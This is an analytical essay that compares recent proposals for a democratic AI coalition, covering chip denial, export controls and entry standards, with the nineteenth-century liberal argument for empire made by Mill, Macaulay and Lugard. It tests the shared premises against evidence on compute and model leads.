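# Proposals for a democratic AI coalition compared with the liberal argument for empire

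## What liberal imperialism was, and why AI strategy invites the comparison

Liberal imperialism is the view that ruling other peoples is justified by liberal ends such as good government, progress and eventual freedom. It flourished in the nineteenth century, above all in Britain and France, when many writers who wanted representative government at home also wanted Indians or Algerians to live under governments that answered to London or Paris.

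Since 2024, several AI executives, researchers and officials have proposed how power should be distributed among countries. A group of democracies, called a democratic AI coalition, would pool its AI chips, models and defence, and deny them to rivals. From that position of strength, it would offer the benefits of AI to states that align with it, and later share them more widely.

The people who propose a coalition do not call it an empire or propose to govern foreign peoples. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says the members of his coalition would be sovereign states that work together and continue to run their own affairs. Ideally, he says, the whole world would eventually join.

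The arguments for a democratic AI coalition resemble the liberal arguments for empire. A British liberal defending rule over India in 1860 could say that Britain was the better governed country, that Indians gained from its rule, that a worse power would step in if Britain left, and that British control would end once its work was done. Supporters of a coalition say that democracies are fitter than autocracies to hold the most powerful AI, that countries that join will gain, that China will take the lead if the democracies do not, and that everyone else will eventually get a share.

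That likeness proves little by itself, because good arguments often have the same form as bad ones, and a premise that was false of the East India Company may be true of an alliance of modern democracies. We therefore need to find out which premises the arguments for empire and for a coalition share, and whether the evidence supports them better now than it did then.

### How liberals came to defend empire

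Liberals did not at first support empire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Colonialism* counts Immanuel Kant, Adam Smith and Denis Diderot among its Enlightenment critics. Smith objected mainly on economic grounds. He thought that colonial dependence distorted trade and that taxpayers at home would end up paying for the soldiers. Diderot objected on moral grounds. He thought that Europeans behaved worse the further they got from the courts and neighbours that kept them in check, and that this made the colonists the uncivilised party.

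David Glenn reports in *Liberalism* that for a brief period in the late eighteenth century, several prominent liberals doubted or campaigned against European colonialism, but by the mid-nineteenth century most leading liberals supported it. The political theorist Sankar Muthu has studied the earlier period, and Jennifer Pitts has studied the later one.

Part of the explanation is a theory of history held by Scottish writers of the eighteenth century. They thought every society moves from hunting to herding, farming and finally commerce, rising from "savagery" through "barbarism" to "civilization". Liberals already believed that all human beings share a capacity for reason and self-government. Uday Mehta, whose reading the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, argues that liberal imperialism came from joining the two ideas. If the capacity for self-government is universal but matures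 only at a late stage of a society's development, a liberal can grant that Indians have it and still say they are not ready to use it.

The theory of stages only partly explains liberal imperialism. Smith was one of the theory's leading exponents, yet he opposed empire. Edmund Burke and Karl Marx, neither of them a liberal of this type, used the same vocabulary of savagery and civilization. The theory made it possible to state the liberal imperialist position, but something else must have made that position attractive, such as interest, rivalry, or confidence after decades of European success.

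John Stuart Mill is the standard example because he openly held both halves of the position. He argued for representative government in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), but he also defended what he himself called despotism for peoples he judged not yet fit for freedom, provided that it improved them and eventually led to self-government.

Mill also worked from the age of seventeen for the East India Company, a private trading corporation that had come to rule much of India. According to David Stack, he started as a clerk in May 1823, became Assistant Examiner in 1836 and Chief Examiner twenty years later, and stayed until the Company was abolished in 1858. He mostly drafted despatches, the official documents that set British policy in India. In his *Autobiography*, Mill says very little about this work except that it gave him a steady income.

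Some liberals backed empire without claiming that it helped its subjects. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French theorist of democracy, supported the conquest of Algeria because he thought it would raise France's standing against rivals such as England and give restless citizens a common cause. He visited in 1841 and conceded that "we are now fighting far more barbarously than the Arabs themselves", but he went on supporting the war, including the burning of crops and the seizure of unarmed civilians. The arguments for a coalition resemble Mill's liberal imperialism, which justified empire only if it benefited the governed, much more than Tocqueville's appeal to national greatness. But a single policy can have both motives, and in the nineteenth century imperial policies usually did.

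### Three terms for control over others

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Latin roots to distinguish "colonialism" from "imperialism", which writers often treat as synonyms. Colonialism comes from *colonus*, or farmer, and suggests permanent settlement. Imperialism comes from *imperium*, or command, which one country can exercise over another with or without settlement. Command is the relevant idea for AI strategy because the proposals don't involve settlement.

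A civilizing mission is the claim that a more advanced society may, or must, direct others for their own improvement. Spanish conquerors made this claim in the Americas, saying they had come to bring Christianity to the people they were subjugating. The French and British empires, which the phrase calls to mind, made it later.

Formal empire is control of another society through annexation and direct government. After France invaded Algeria in 1830, for example, French soldiers and officials governed it under direction from Paris.

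Informal empire is effective control of a formally independent state through trade, finance, treaties or the threat of force. After the Opium Wars, for example, the emperor of China kept his throne, but treaties that Britain had won by force opened China's ports and fixed its tariffs.

Real cases do not always fit neatly into formal or informal empire. Princes went on reigning over large parts of India under British supremacy, and the thesis *John Stuart Mill and the East India Company 1848 to 1858* describes how Mill handled the Company's dealings with them in its last decade. His daily work was therefore closer to managing client states than to governing a province. The distinction matters a good deal for the AI proposals. A coalition of states that keep their own governments, laws and armies cannot be a formal empire. Whether it could gradually become an informal one is much harder to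 say, and depends partly on who controls the inputs needed to build AI.

### Who has the compute

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. It is expensive. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies that give a breakdown, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Compute is also scarce. The heads of most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can buy, even though the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips*.

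Supply lags because production depends on a few bottlenecks, and the slowest one limits output. A handful of firms design AI chips, and chips designed by the American company Nvidia provide more than 66% of the capacity in use. Nearly all of these firms use one manufacturer, TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC needs a special fast memory that comes mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The most advanced chips also require a type of lithography machine, used to etch tiny features onto silicon, that only ASML in the Netherlands knows how to build.

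Because there are so few suppliers, nearly all of them in the United States or countries friendly to it, governments can restrict supply. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them to another Nvidia chip in April 2025, and partly relaxed them later that year. Several allies also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The coalition proposals would extend this existing, though leaky, policy of denying compute to a rival.

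The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and puts 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries together, including Japan, India and the whole of Europe, have a little under a fifth. In May 2025, Epoch AI used a different method and found a similar split, with about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI chip clusters in the United States and 15% in China.

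The Chinese number is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025, a unit analysts base on Nvidia's H100 chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. This does not change who is ahead, and home production will not close the gap soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

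Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's figures. The 72% on American soil is a measure of location, not ownership, and the two shares are close only by coincidence. A government that hosts a data centre does not necessarily control what runs in it.

"The democracies" have very unequal bargaining power. Americans control most of the finished chips. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan control steps in production that the Americans cannot yet do without. Most other democracies control neither.

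### Who has the models

The lead in models is narrower than the lead in chips. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong with one each. These counts are rough because the list is hand-picked and a country gets credit for a model if even one of its authors is based there. They also don't measure quality. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, puts the best American systems "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones but notes that such estimates are uncertain.

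Anthropic attributes the small gap to smuggled chips, Chinese firms' use of data centres abroad, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). It also says China's laboratories have world-class talent. Tighter controls should widen the gap if it is small mainly because of the first three factors, but they may achieve less than hoped if the main reason is talent.

### Why some developers expect AI to decide who is strong

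The proposals invite comparison with empire because their proponents expect AI to become a major source of national power, not just another export industry. Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", perhaps within a year or two if present trends continue, and he thinks AI would then be the main source of military and economic power for any nation. He imagines a hundred million such geniuses, with ten million working on military strategy, ten million on making drones, ten million on weapons research, and so on. He thinks a war between a country that had this and one that did not, or one that was three years behind, might be like World War II Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. In its paper, Anthropic likewise expects AI to become powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations.

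These two documents come from one company and its chief executive, so they amount to one opinion, and the company competes with the Chinese laboratories whose chip supply it wants to cut off. Mill, similarly, drew a salary from the institution whose rule he defended. These interests don't show that either argument is wrong, but they are a reason to examine the evidence closely. The claim that compute matters for building AI is well supported, if only by what companies are willing to pay for it, but the claim that a lead in AI will turn into a crushing military advantage is still a prediction.

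Amodei cites at least one imperial precedent, the East India Company. He groups it with the big American corporations of the Gilded Age as firms that grew strong enough to capture the state or behave like states themselves. He concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and that each needs checks on its power.

His analogy of Marines and swordsmen also fits some pairs of countries better than others. It requires a gap of about three years, or an opponent with no powerful AI at all. The American lead over China is currently a matter of months, and even the lead that Anthropic hopes to lock in by tightening controls is only 12 to 24 months. The countries closest to the swordsmen's position are the many that build no frontier models and own few chips. They would have to rely on someone else's AI stack (the chips, data centres, cloud services, models and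 applications that an AI service depends on), and its owners could in principle withhold it.

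## What the coalition proposals say

Countries that depend on someone else's AI would deal with a democratic AI coalition as applicants or customers. Seven texts written between June 2024 and June 2026 describe, in widely varying detail, what the coalition might ask of these countries and offer them. The writers agree that democracies should lead in AI, and nearly all see China as the rival. They agree much less about who may join and what should happen to states that stay out.

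### The proposals of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He illustrates the value of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 troops in the war, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because the leader could find and destroy the other side's submarines and missile launchers first.

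He therefore wants an alliance of democracies, led by the United States, to keep what he calls a "healthy lead". With a lead of two years rather than two months, laboratories could stop for six months to check that their systems are safe. The lead would also let the United States enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. His model is the nuclear bargain, in which countries agreed not to build bombs in return for help with civilian nuclear technology, and American military power backed the agreement. He calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", because in a close race either side would gain too much by breaking it.

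Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024 that a democratic vision for AI must prevail over an authoritarian one. His article, *Who will control the future of AI?*, called for a coalition led by the United States and made up of countries that McKay's *Sam Altman Advocates for U.S. Leadership in AI Development* describes as like-minded. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* lists his four proposals as stronger security for AI models, more physical infrastructure, a coherent trade diplomacy for AI, and new ways of setting global norms.

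Altman said that democratic AI would spread its benefits around the world while authoritarian AI would concentrate power. He wanted American firms to spread those benefits by widening access to AI, using computing infrastructure built with public and private money. OpenAI is one of those firms, so the coalition would partly be inviting other countries to become OpenAI's customers.

Amodei described the bargain with other countries more fully in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called the plan an "entente", a term for an understanding between allied powers. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark quotes the central passage and argues against it.

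In that passage the coalition first secures its own chip supply, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It then turns its lead, which may be temporary, into "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition offers to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. As they accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they too would do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up and many people thought liberal democracy had won for good.

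Aschenbrenner and Amodei both modelled their offers on nuclear diplomacy, and Amodei named Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme. But they would ask for different things in return. Eisenhower asked countries to forgo military uses of one technology, and Aschenbrenner's safety norms are a similar demand. Amodei's entente would ask countries to support a political programme, which would affect much more of their foreign policy and is closer to what a patron asks of a client.

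*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, which the Hoover Institution published on 4 December 2024, was the last and most cautious of that year's proposals. It was written by Hoover fellow Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, all of whom had long careers in or near government. They take no position on whether AI will soon match humans at every kind of task, but they worry that an enemy might surprise the democracies with a use of AI that nobody had prepared for.

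The proposals set out three circles of cooperation. The smallest would do secret defence work. It would find out what hostile states could do with advanced AI, sometimes by training models designed to cause harm, and develop countermeasures. It would grow out of the British and American AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test new models. Members would have to be "ready, willing, and able", and even Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with Britain and the United States, would have no automatic right to join.

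The second circle would include the countries that supply the hardware for AI. Zelikow and colleagues would welcome China into it if China set up its own safety institute. The widest circle would share scientific findings with everyone. Zelikow and colleagues point to an AI safety panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which then included thirty countries, China among them.

They also discuss, but decline to endorse, the Atoms for Peace bargain, in which the leading AI producers would share benefits with states that accept safeguards. They think it is "premature and unwise" to copy nuclear arrangements that formally divide the world into haves and have-nots, because the supposed haves have not yet settled their own principles. They also do not expect arms control to help quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement,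 and did so only after the worst of the confrontation had passed.

### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the three main texts of 2026, and Amodei thanks Cuéllar and Matheny for comments on his June essay, so the opinions in the seven texts are not all independent.

The first, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared on 26 January. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls it a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, though it is much darker. Amodei fears that a government with powerful AI could repress its people without needing soldiers or police who might refuse orders. It could also gain power over other countries, which he thinks would be as helpless as mice against humans if they lacked equivalent AI.

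He proposes five defences, none of which is an offer to share benefits. Democracies should sell no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. They should use AI to defend themselves and friends such as Ukraine and Taiwan, and let their intelligence services use it to weaken autocracies from the inside. They should set firm limits on their own use of AI. They should then base an international taboo on those limits, under which the worst uses might count as crimes against humanity. Finally, they should watch AI companies closely.

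Amodei says that if the United States and its allies became predominant in AI, they could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He also raises, without committing himself to it, the more ambitious possibility that people will no longer be able to accept autocracy, much as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. A coalition that adopted this as a goal would be trying to change how other countries govern themselves, which goes well beyond defending its members.

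The second text, the policy paper Anthropic published on 14 May, describes two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, every leading AI laboratory is in the United States, American AI is "the backbone of the global economy", and Chinese firms compete only in a few autocracies. The lead makes America and its allies more attractive partners, and new partners enlarge the market for American AI, which strengthens the lead. In the bad one, Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread to countries around the world, especially poorer ones, and give Beijing influence over their economies.

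To reach the good version, Anthropic asks American policymakers to close the gaps in export controls, stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models by distillation, and promote the export of American AI. It cites a study's estimate that, with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. One gap is that American export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. To close this gap, the United States would need some say over who may rent data centres in other countries.

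The paper has no membership rule, because it describes a market and a set of alliances more than an organisation. It allows for talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. But Anthropic thinks such talks go best when the United States has a large lead, and that a lead would also give the country leverage over China on trade and strategy.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, comes closest to a charter. Its fifth section proposes a global coalition that would draw other countries in "by making it more and more attractive" to belong, and less and less attractive to stay out. Amodei gives it six operating goals:

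- Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would tighten their export controls together.
- They would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so that companies face compatible standards. Their police and intelligence services would work together against terrorists who misuse AI.
- They would spread AI's economic benefits faster within the coalition and help bring them to developing countries, for example by harmonising the approval of new medicines.
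- They would defend one another with AI and against hostile AI. This means producing enough drones, cyberdefences and classified compute, and sharing intelligence.
- They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.
- They would help one another through employment crises, which can spread across borders.

The fifth goal is also an entry requirement. The coalition would start with democracies that already agree with one another, then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. On a literal reading, a country without competitive elections could join if it met those standards. Doing so would not be easy, because the safeguards Amodei has in mind assume courts and legislatures that can stop the executive. These safeguards include a legal check on autonomous weapons, perhaps with judges able to switch them off, and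 a ban on using such weapons against a country's own people. Governments could no longer get around privacy law by buying personal data from companies, and anyone facing government action would have access to AI as capable as the government's.

He does not say who would decide whether a country had met the standards, how members would vote, or what would happen if a founding member broke the rules. These would be large omissions in a charter, though perhaps not in a few pages of an essay that also covers tax policy and drug approval. Until such rules exist, the country that owns most of the chips would most likely decide who meets the standards.

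### What changed between 2024 and 2026

In 2024 Amodei placed conditions on the countries that would receive the benefits, and by January 2026 he was also worried about the countries that would distribute them. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat and democracies with strong AI second, ahead of both non-democratic states with large data centres and AI companies, including his own. He compares arming democracies to relying on an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. One reason he gives for this concern is that the legal safeguards against abuse are already eroding in some democracies.

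His rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers mass surveillance of a country's own citizens and mass propaganda completely illegitimate. He finds autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions harder to judge, because democracies may need them to defend themselves. He would allow both under close scrutiny, but he particularly fears a drone army that a handful of people could operate without anyone else's cooperation.

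Most of these limits protect a member's own citizens. They would stop an American president from turning drones on Americans, but they put much less restriction on how the coalition may treat people outside it. Amodei does suggest that certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons should count as crimes against humanity, which would protect foreigners too. The general rule is looser because it relies on comparing the coalition's conduct with that of autocracies, and the result depends on who makes the comparison.

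The June essay adds an explicit statement that members would remain sovereign. This is slightly at odds with the fifth goal, since surveillance law and the use of force at home are among a state's most domestic affairs. Sovereign states often accept such conditions in treaties, so the goal can be compatible with sovereignty if states join freely. Whether they do is harder to judge when the coalition also intends to put states that stay outside at a disadvantage.

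The change varies across the 2026 texts. None of the three requests in Anthropic's May paper would limit what the US government itself may do with AI, and the paper doesn't address partners' sovereignty.

Amodei's language about force and speed softened too. He wrote of a "stick" in 2024 and of "mutual defense" in June 2026, although he still wants democracies to outmatch autocracies militarily. He originally wanted the entente to scale quickly, but in January 2026 he argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer of a few years, part of which they could use to build AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner had made much the same case for having a lead in his 2024 writing.

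### Where the authors disagree

The proposals differ most on whether to sell American AI widely or keep it within a trusted group. The argument for selling is that a country which builds its economy on American chips and models will not build it on Chinese ones. Anthropic accepts this argument in its May paper and supports the Trump administration's efforts to export American AI. Yet in January Amodei ridicules a version of it, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. In June he again rejects the aim to "diffuse our technology stack around the world", because he thinks it treats a technology comparable to nuclear weapons as ordinary trade.

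Anthropic and its chief executive disagree less than this suggests. The January passage is about sales to China, which Anthropic also opposes, and opposing those sales is consistent with wanting to sell to everyone else. But the texts still imply different policies toward a country that is neither a democracy nor an enemy, such as a Gulf monarchy that wants large data centres. The reasoning in the May paper favours a sale there because it keeps Huawei out, while the reasoning in the June essay implies that the monarchy should first meet the coalition's standards. In January Amodei also warned that such governments could seize the data centres on their soil and use the AI inside for their own ends.

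The June essay is unclear about which countries would lose access. Amodei says the coalition should deny the supply chain to "those outside it", but shortly afterwards he says it should deny chips to "adversaries". Most countries would be neither members nor adversaries. Kenya, for example, could keep buying chips without joining if only adversaries lost access. If all outsiders did, it would have to join to get chips, which would make the offer much harder to refuse.

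Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wants to spread access much further. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he argued on 28 July that widely available "personal superintelligence" would protect people from control by a handful of companies and governments. His worry applies to a coalition of democracies as well as to China. A day earlier, Amodei had called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and distillation techniques that help China build powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He did not ask for a complete ban on open-weight models.

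Tegmark also disputes whether the democracies should try to win at all. He calls the entente a "suicide race" because if the West tries to pull ahead, China will do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. He thinks developers will build AI that matches people at nearly every mental task before anyone knows how to control it, so it won't matter who finishes first. He wants each country to allow only AI that meets national safety standards, as countries already do with drugs and aircraft. AI that nobody can control would fail to meet those standards and stay off the market.

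Amodei answered in January 2026 that authoritarian countries would keep going if the democracies slowed down, and that nobody can make them stop. Tegmark had already argued that no government wants to lose control of its own AI, so China would have a selfish reason to hold back. The dispute therefore depends on how likely each side thinks loss of control is, and on whether Chinese leaders would see the danger in time. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories have since taken a position closer to Tegmark's. According to Axios, they petitioned Washington in July 2026 to create international tools for slowing AI down if it begins to escape human control.

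Weaker countries would not necessarily have more freedom without the coalition. Tegmark expects that once the United States and China have adopted safety standards, they will join in "strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit", so that companies can't escape to places with weak governments. The two powers would then be enforcing rules that small countries did not write.

Schmidt has also proposed a different approach, with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War* compares this doctrine to the nuclear standoff between the superpowers. A state that raced to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. This threat would restrain the great powers whether or not they were democratic, and the doctrine has no obvious place for countries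 too weak to threaten sabotage.

The seven main texts compare as follows.

| Text | Who may join | Means | Treatment of rivals | Intended end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, June 2024 | Democratic allies, led by the United States | A lead of about two years; secure laboratories | Outpace them; enforce safety norms on them | A non-proliferation regime backed by American power |
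| Altman, July 2024 | Like-minded countries, led by the United States | Security, infrastructure, trade diplomacy, global norms | Stay ahead of them | Democratic AI whose benefits spread worldwide |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Democracies, then countries that support their strategy | Chip denial, military superiority, shared benefits | Isolate them until they accept the bargain | An "eternal 1991" |
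| Zelikow and colleagues, December 2024 | A small core of capable allies, with wider circles around it | Threat assessment and countermeasures | Defend against them; admit China to the outer circles | Protection from surprise, with wider cooperation on safety |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | The United States and its democratic allies | Chip denial, AI for defence, limits on use at home | Contain and weaken autocracies | A taboo on AI-powered tyranny; perhaps the end of autocracy |
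| Anthropic, May 2026 | No rule; allies and customers of American AI | Tighter controls, action against distillation, exports | Keep China 12 to 24 months behind; talk about safety | An international order led by democracies |
| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | Democracies first, then any country that meets the standards | Six operating goals, including shared chips and mutual defence | Deny them chips; contain and outcompete them | Ideally, every country a member and still sovereign |

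## The liberal argument for empire, premise by premise

The defenders of British rule in India also had an end state in mind, though they were vague about when it would arrive. Thomas Babington Macaulay, a Whig politician on the government board that supervised the East India Company, described it in *Government of India*, a speech to the House of Commons on 10 July 1833. He was defending a bill that would end the Company's monopoly of the China trade but leave it in charge of India. He said the task was to give "a good government to a people to whom we cannot give a free ...".

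Every step of the liberal argument for empire appears somewhere in his speech. Mill worked out the moral theory behind it a generation later, and Frederick Lugard, a soldier who became governor of Nigeria, adapted it to Africa in 1922. None of them wrote it as a list, but it comes to this:

1. We are better governed than the people we rule.
2. Our direction benefits them.
3. Without us, a worse power or a worse condition would prevail.
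4. Our control is temporary.
5. Therefore we may decide for them now.

The conclusion follows only if the argument also includes a rule about when one party may decide for another. A Swiss voter might think that Switzerland is better governed than Italy, and even that Italians would gain from a few years of Swiss administration, without thinking that Switzerland has the right to run Italy.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, never for the adult's own good. He exempted from this rule children and whole societies he considered still in their childhood. A despot could legitimately rule such a society if he aimed to improve it and succeeded. The exemption would end once a society's people could improve through free discussion.

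Mill's rule therefore adds to premise 1 the claim that Indians cannot yet run good institutions like Britain's themselves. Few people in British politics disputed this. Macaulay told the Commons that James Mill, John Stuart's father and a strong believer in universal suffrage, had been asked whether representative government was practicable in India. He had answered that it was "utterly out of the question".

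### What each premise contributes

Premise 1 is meant to justify rule by Britain in particular. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill accepts that a people without freedom might progress under a good despot, but he thinks a good native despot is a rare accident, while a more civilised country ought to be able to supply good rulers one after another. Without this advantage, Britain would have no better claim to rule than an Indian prince or France.

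Mill also saw that premise 1 established little by itself. British government was good because it answered to the people it governed, and in India it did not. He called British rule there a despotism, and doubted that despotism by twenty million people was necessarily better than despotism by a few. Foreign rulers, he argued, had to learn slowly what any competent native knew by instinct, and they tended to trust whoever flattered them.

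Macaulay had noticed the same problem as a member of Parliament. He complained that a minister explaining a plan to govern a hundred million people drew a smaller audience than a bill about a turnpike road. He said the Commons had neither the time nor the knowledge to supervise India, and no motive to acquire the knowledge. So Parliament, the institution that did most to make Britain well governed, hardly supervised India, where premise 1 was supposed to justify British power.

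Premise 2 separates liberal empire from plunder. Macaulay credited the Company with ending wars between petty dynasties, suppressing raiders and tolerating all religions, and he hoped it would soon give India a single code of laws. He admitted that the Company's early record included cruel wars and that Indians still paid heavy taxes. Mill set a higher standard. He considered British rule legitimate only if it did more to help Indians advance than any other available form of government would. He called rulers who did not even try to meet this standard "selfish usurpers".

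Lugard (1922), in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa*, claimed that empire benefited both sides. Africans got manufactured goods and the rule of law, while Europeans got food and raw materials, such as the oil nuts that he said had been rotting in the forests. He was writing partly for British workers who suspected that only capitalists profited from empire. He told them that Nigeria's trade had passed £42 million in 1920, probably helped by a temporary boom, and that British ships had carried about 97% of it. These figures show that Britain gained, but not how much a Nigerian farmer gained or whether he could have sold the same nuts without a British governor.

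That last possibility is why the argument needs premise 3. If Indians or Nigerians could have had the benefits through trade and teaching, nobody had to rule them. Macaulay came close to conceding this when he said that Britain would be better off with Indians who were well governed under their own kings, "wearing our broadcloth, and working with our cutlery", than with poor and badly governed subjects. To defend British rule as well as British trade, he had to say what would happen without British rule. He insisted on comparing British India with the country the Company had found, not with the Mughal empire at its height under Akbar. He described the India of the early eighteenth century as a chaos in which a hundred dynasties rose and fell within a generation.

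The three writers had different dangers in mind:

- Macaulay feared disorder, which would hurt Indians.
- Mill's remark about a worse power does not concern India at all. He was writing about self-governing colonies such as Canada and Australia. If they left the empire, he thought, a rival "either more despotic or closer at hand" might absorb them and become a greater threat to its neighbours.
- Lugard feared for Britain. Other empires were closing their colonies to British trade with tariffs. Without naval bases and raw materials of its own, he argued, Britain would survive only on terms set by stronger nations.

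Macaulay's reason could in principle persuade an Indian, because it concerns what would happen to Indians. Lugard's argument gives a Nigerian no reason to accept British rule unless he already prefers Britain to its rivals. A danger to the ruler may justify self-defence, but it does not by itself justify deciding on someone else's behalf.

Premise 4 makes the argument compatible with liberalism. Liberals thought that people are entitled to govern themselves once they are able to, so they could not defend permanent imperial rule without denying that its subjects had this right or could ever become able to exercise it. Macaulay said that Indians might one day demand European institutions, and that this would be "the proudest day in English history". He did not know whether that day would ever come, but he promised never to delay it. He was especially proud of a clause in the bill that forbade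 excluding any Indian from office because of colour, descent or religion, but he wanted Indians to enter high office only gradually.

A promise to leave also makes mistakes about the other premises easier to tolerate. If British rule was doing harm, ten years of it would do much less than a hundred. A supporter who was unsure about the benefits could still back a short experiment, but should not have backed an indefinite one.

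Lugard gave up most of premise 4. He reports in his book that experts agree that complete independence for Africans is "not as yet visible on the horizon of time". He governed through African chiefs but kept the most important powers for the British governor, and said that these were not temporary restraints to be lifted as soon as possible. His case rests almost entirely on the benefits of British rule and on Africans' supposed inability to stand alone. His trusteeship is hard to distinguish from permanent rule because it has no point at which the British expect to leave.

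### The coalition's argument in the same form

The case for a democratic AI coalition can be written in the same five steps:

1. Democracies can be trusted with powerful AI more than autocracies can.
2. Countries that join the coalition will share in the benefits of AI.
3. If the democracies do not lead, China will.
4. The coalition will share more widely as other countries come to meet its terms, until ideally everyone belongs.
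5. Therefore the democracies may take the lead now, deny the technology to their rivals and set the terms on which other countries get it.

This reconstruction fits Amodei's essays of October 2024 and June 2026 best and Zelikow and colleagues worst, because they decline to endorse a bargain between haves and have-nots. Amodei's critics don't necessarily have empire in mind. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* draws its historical parallel with the armed alliances that preceded the First World War. Its concern is that two blocs will drag each other into a catastrophe, which could happen even if both treated weaker countries well.

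The argument for a coalition has a weaker conclusion than the argument for empire. It supports a right to lead, to withhold a technology and to set conditions, but no right to govern. Lugard listed the powers that he kept from Nigerian chiefs. They could not raise armed forces, impose their own taxes, make laws without the governor's approval, take land for public or commercial purposes, or exercise authority over foreigners. The governor could also reject a new chief or depose an existing one. The coalition proposals include none of these powers. Amodei's entry standards come closest, but a country could avoid them by staying out.

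A weaker conclusion also needs less support. Governments often refuse to export weapons, and nobody expects them to prove first that they are better governed than the buyer. If Chinese AI would seriously threaten the democracies, premise 3 alone may justify keeping chips from China. It does much less to justify setting terms for Kenya, which threatens nobody. To justify those terms, the coalition needs to show that its offer is good, that Kenya can realistically refuse it, and that the promise of wider sharing is credible.

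Premise 1 also differs in whom it compares. Macaulay and Mill compared the ruler with the ruled and found Indians unfit to govern themselves, while the coalition's supporters compare the democracies with China. They can hold their view of China and still think that Kenyans, Brazilians and Indonesians are perfectly able to run their own countries. Their argument therefore drops the claim that the ruled were unfit for self-government, which was the most insulting part of the liberal argument for empire and did the most to justify direct rule. Some of that claim may return through the entry standards, since the coalition would be grading how applicants treat their own citizens.

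Of Mill's examples, Canada resembles a coalition member more than India does. By 1861 Canada ran its own internal affairs and could even tax British goods, but Britain decided on war and peace for both countries. Mill thought Britain should make up for this inequality by paying much of the cost of defending the colonies, opening every government post in the empire to colonists on equal terms, and letting a colony leave if it still wanted to after giving the union a fair trial. He thought protection alone was not a fair exchange for having no say over war and peace, except for a community too weak to survive without that protection.

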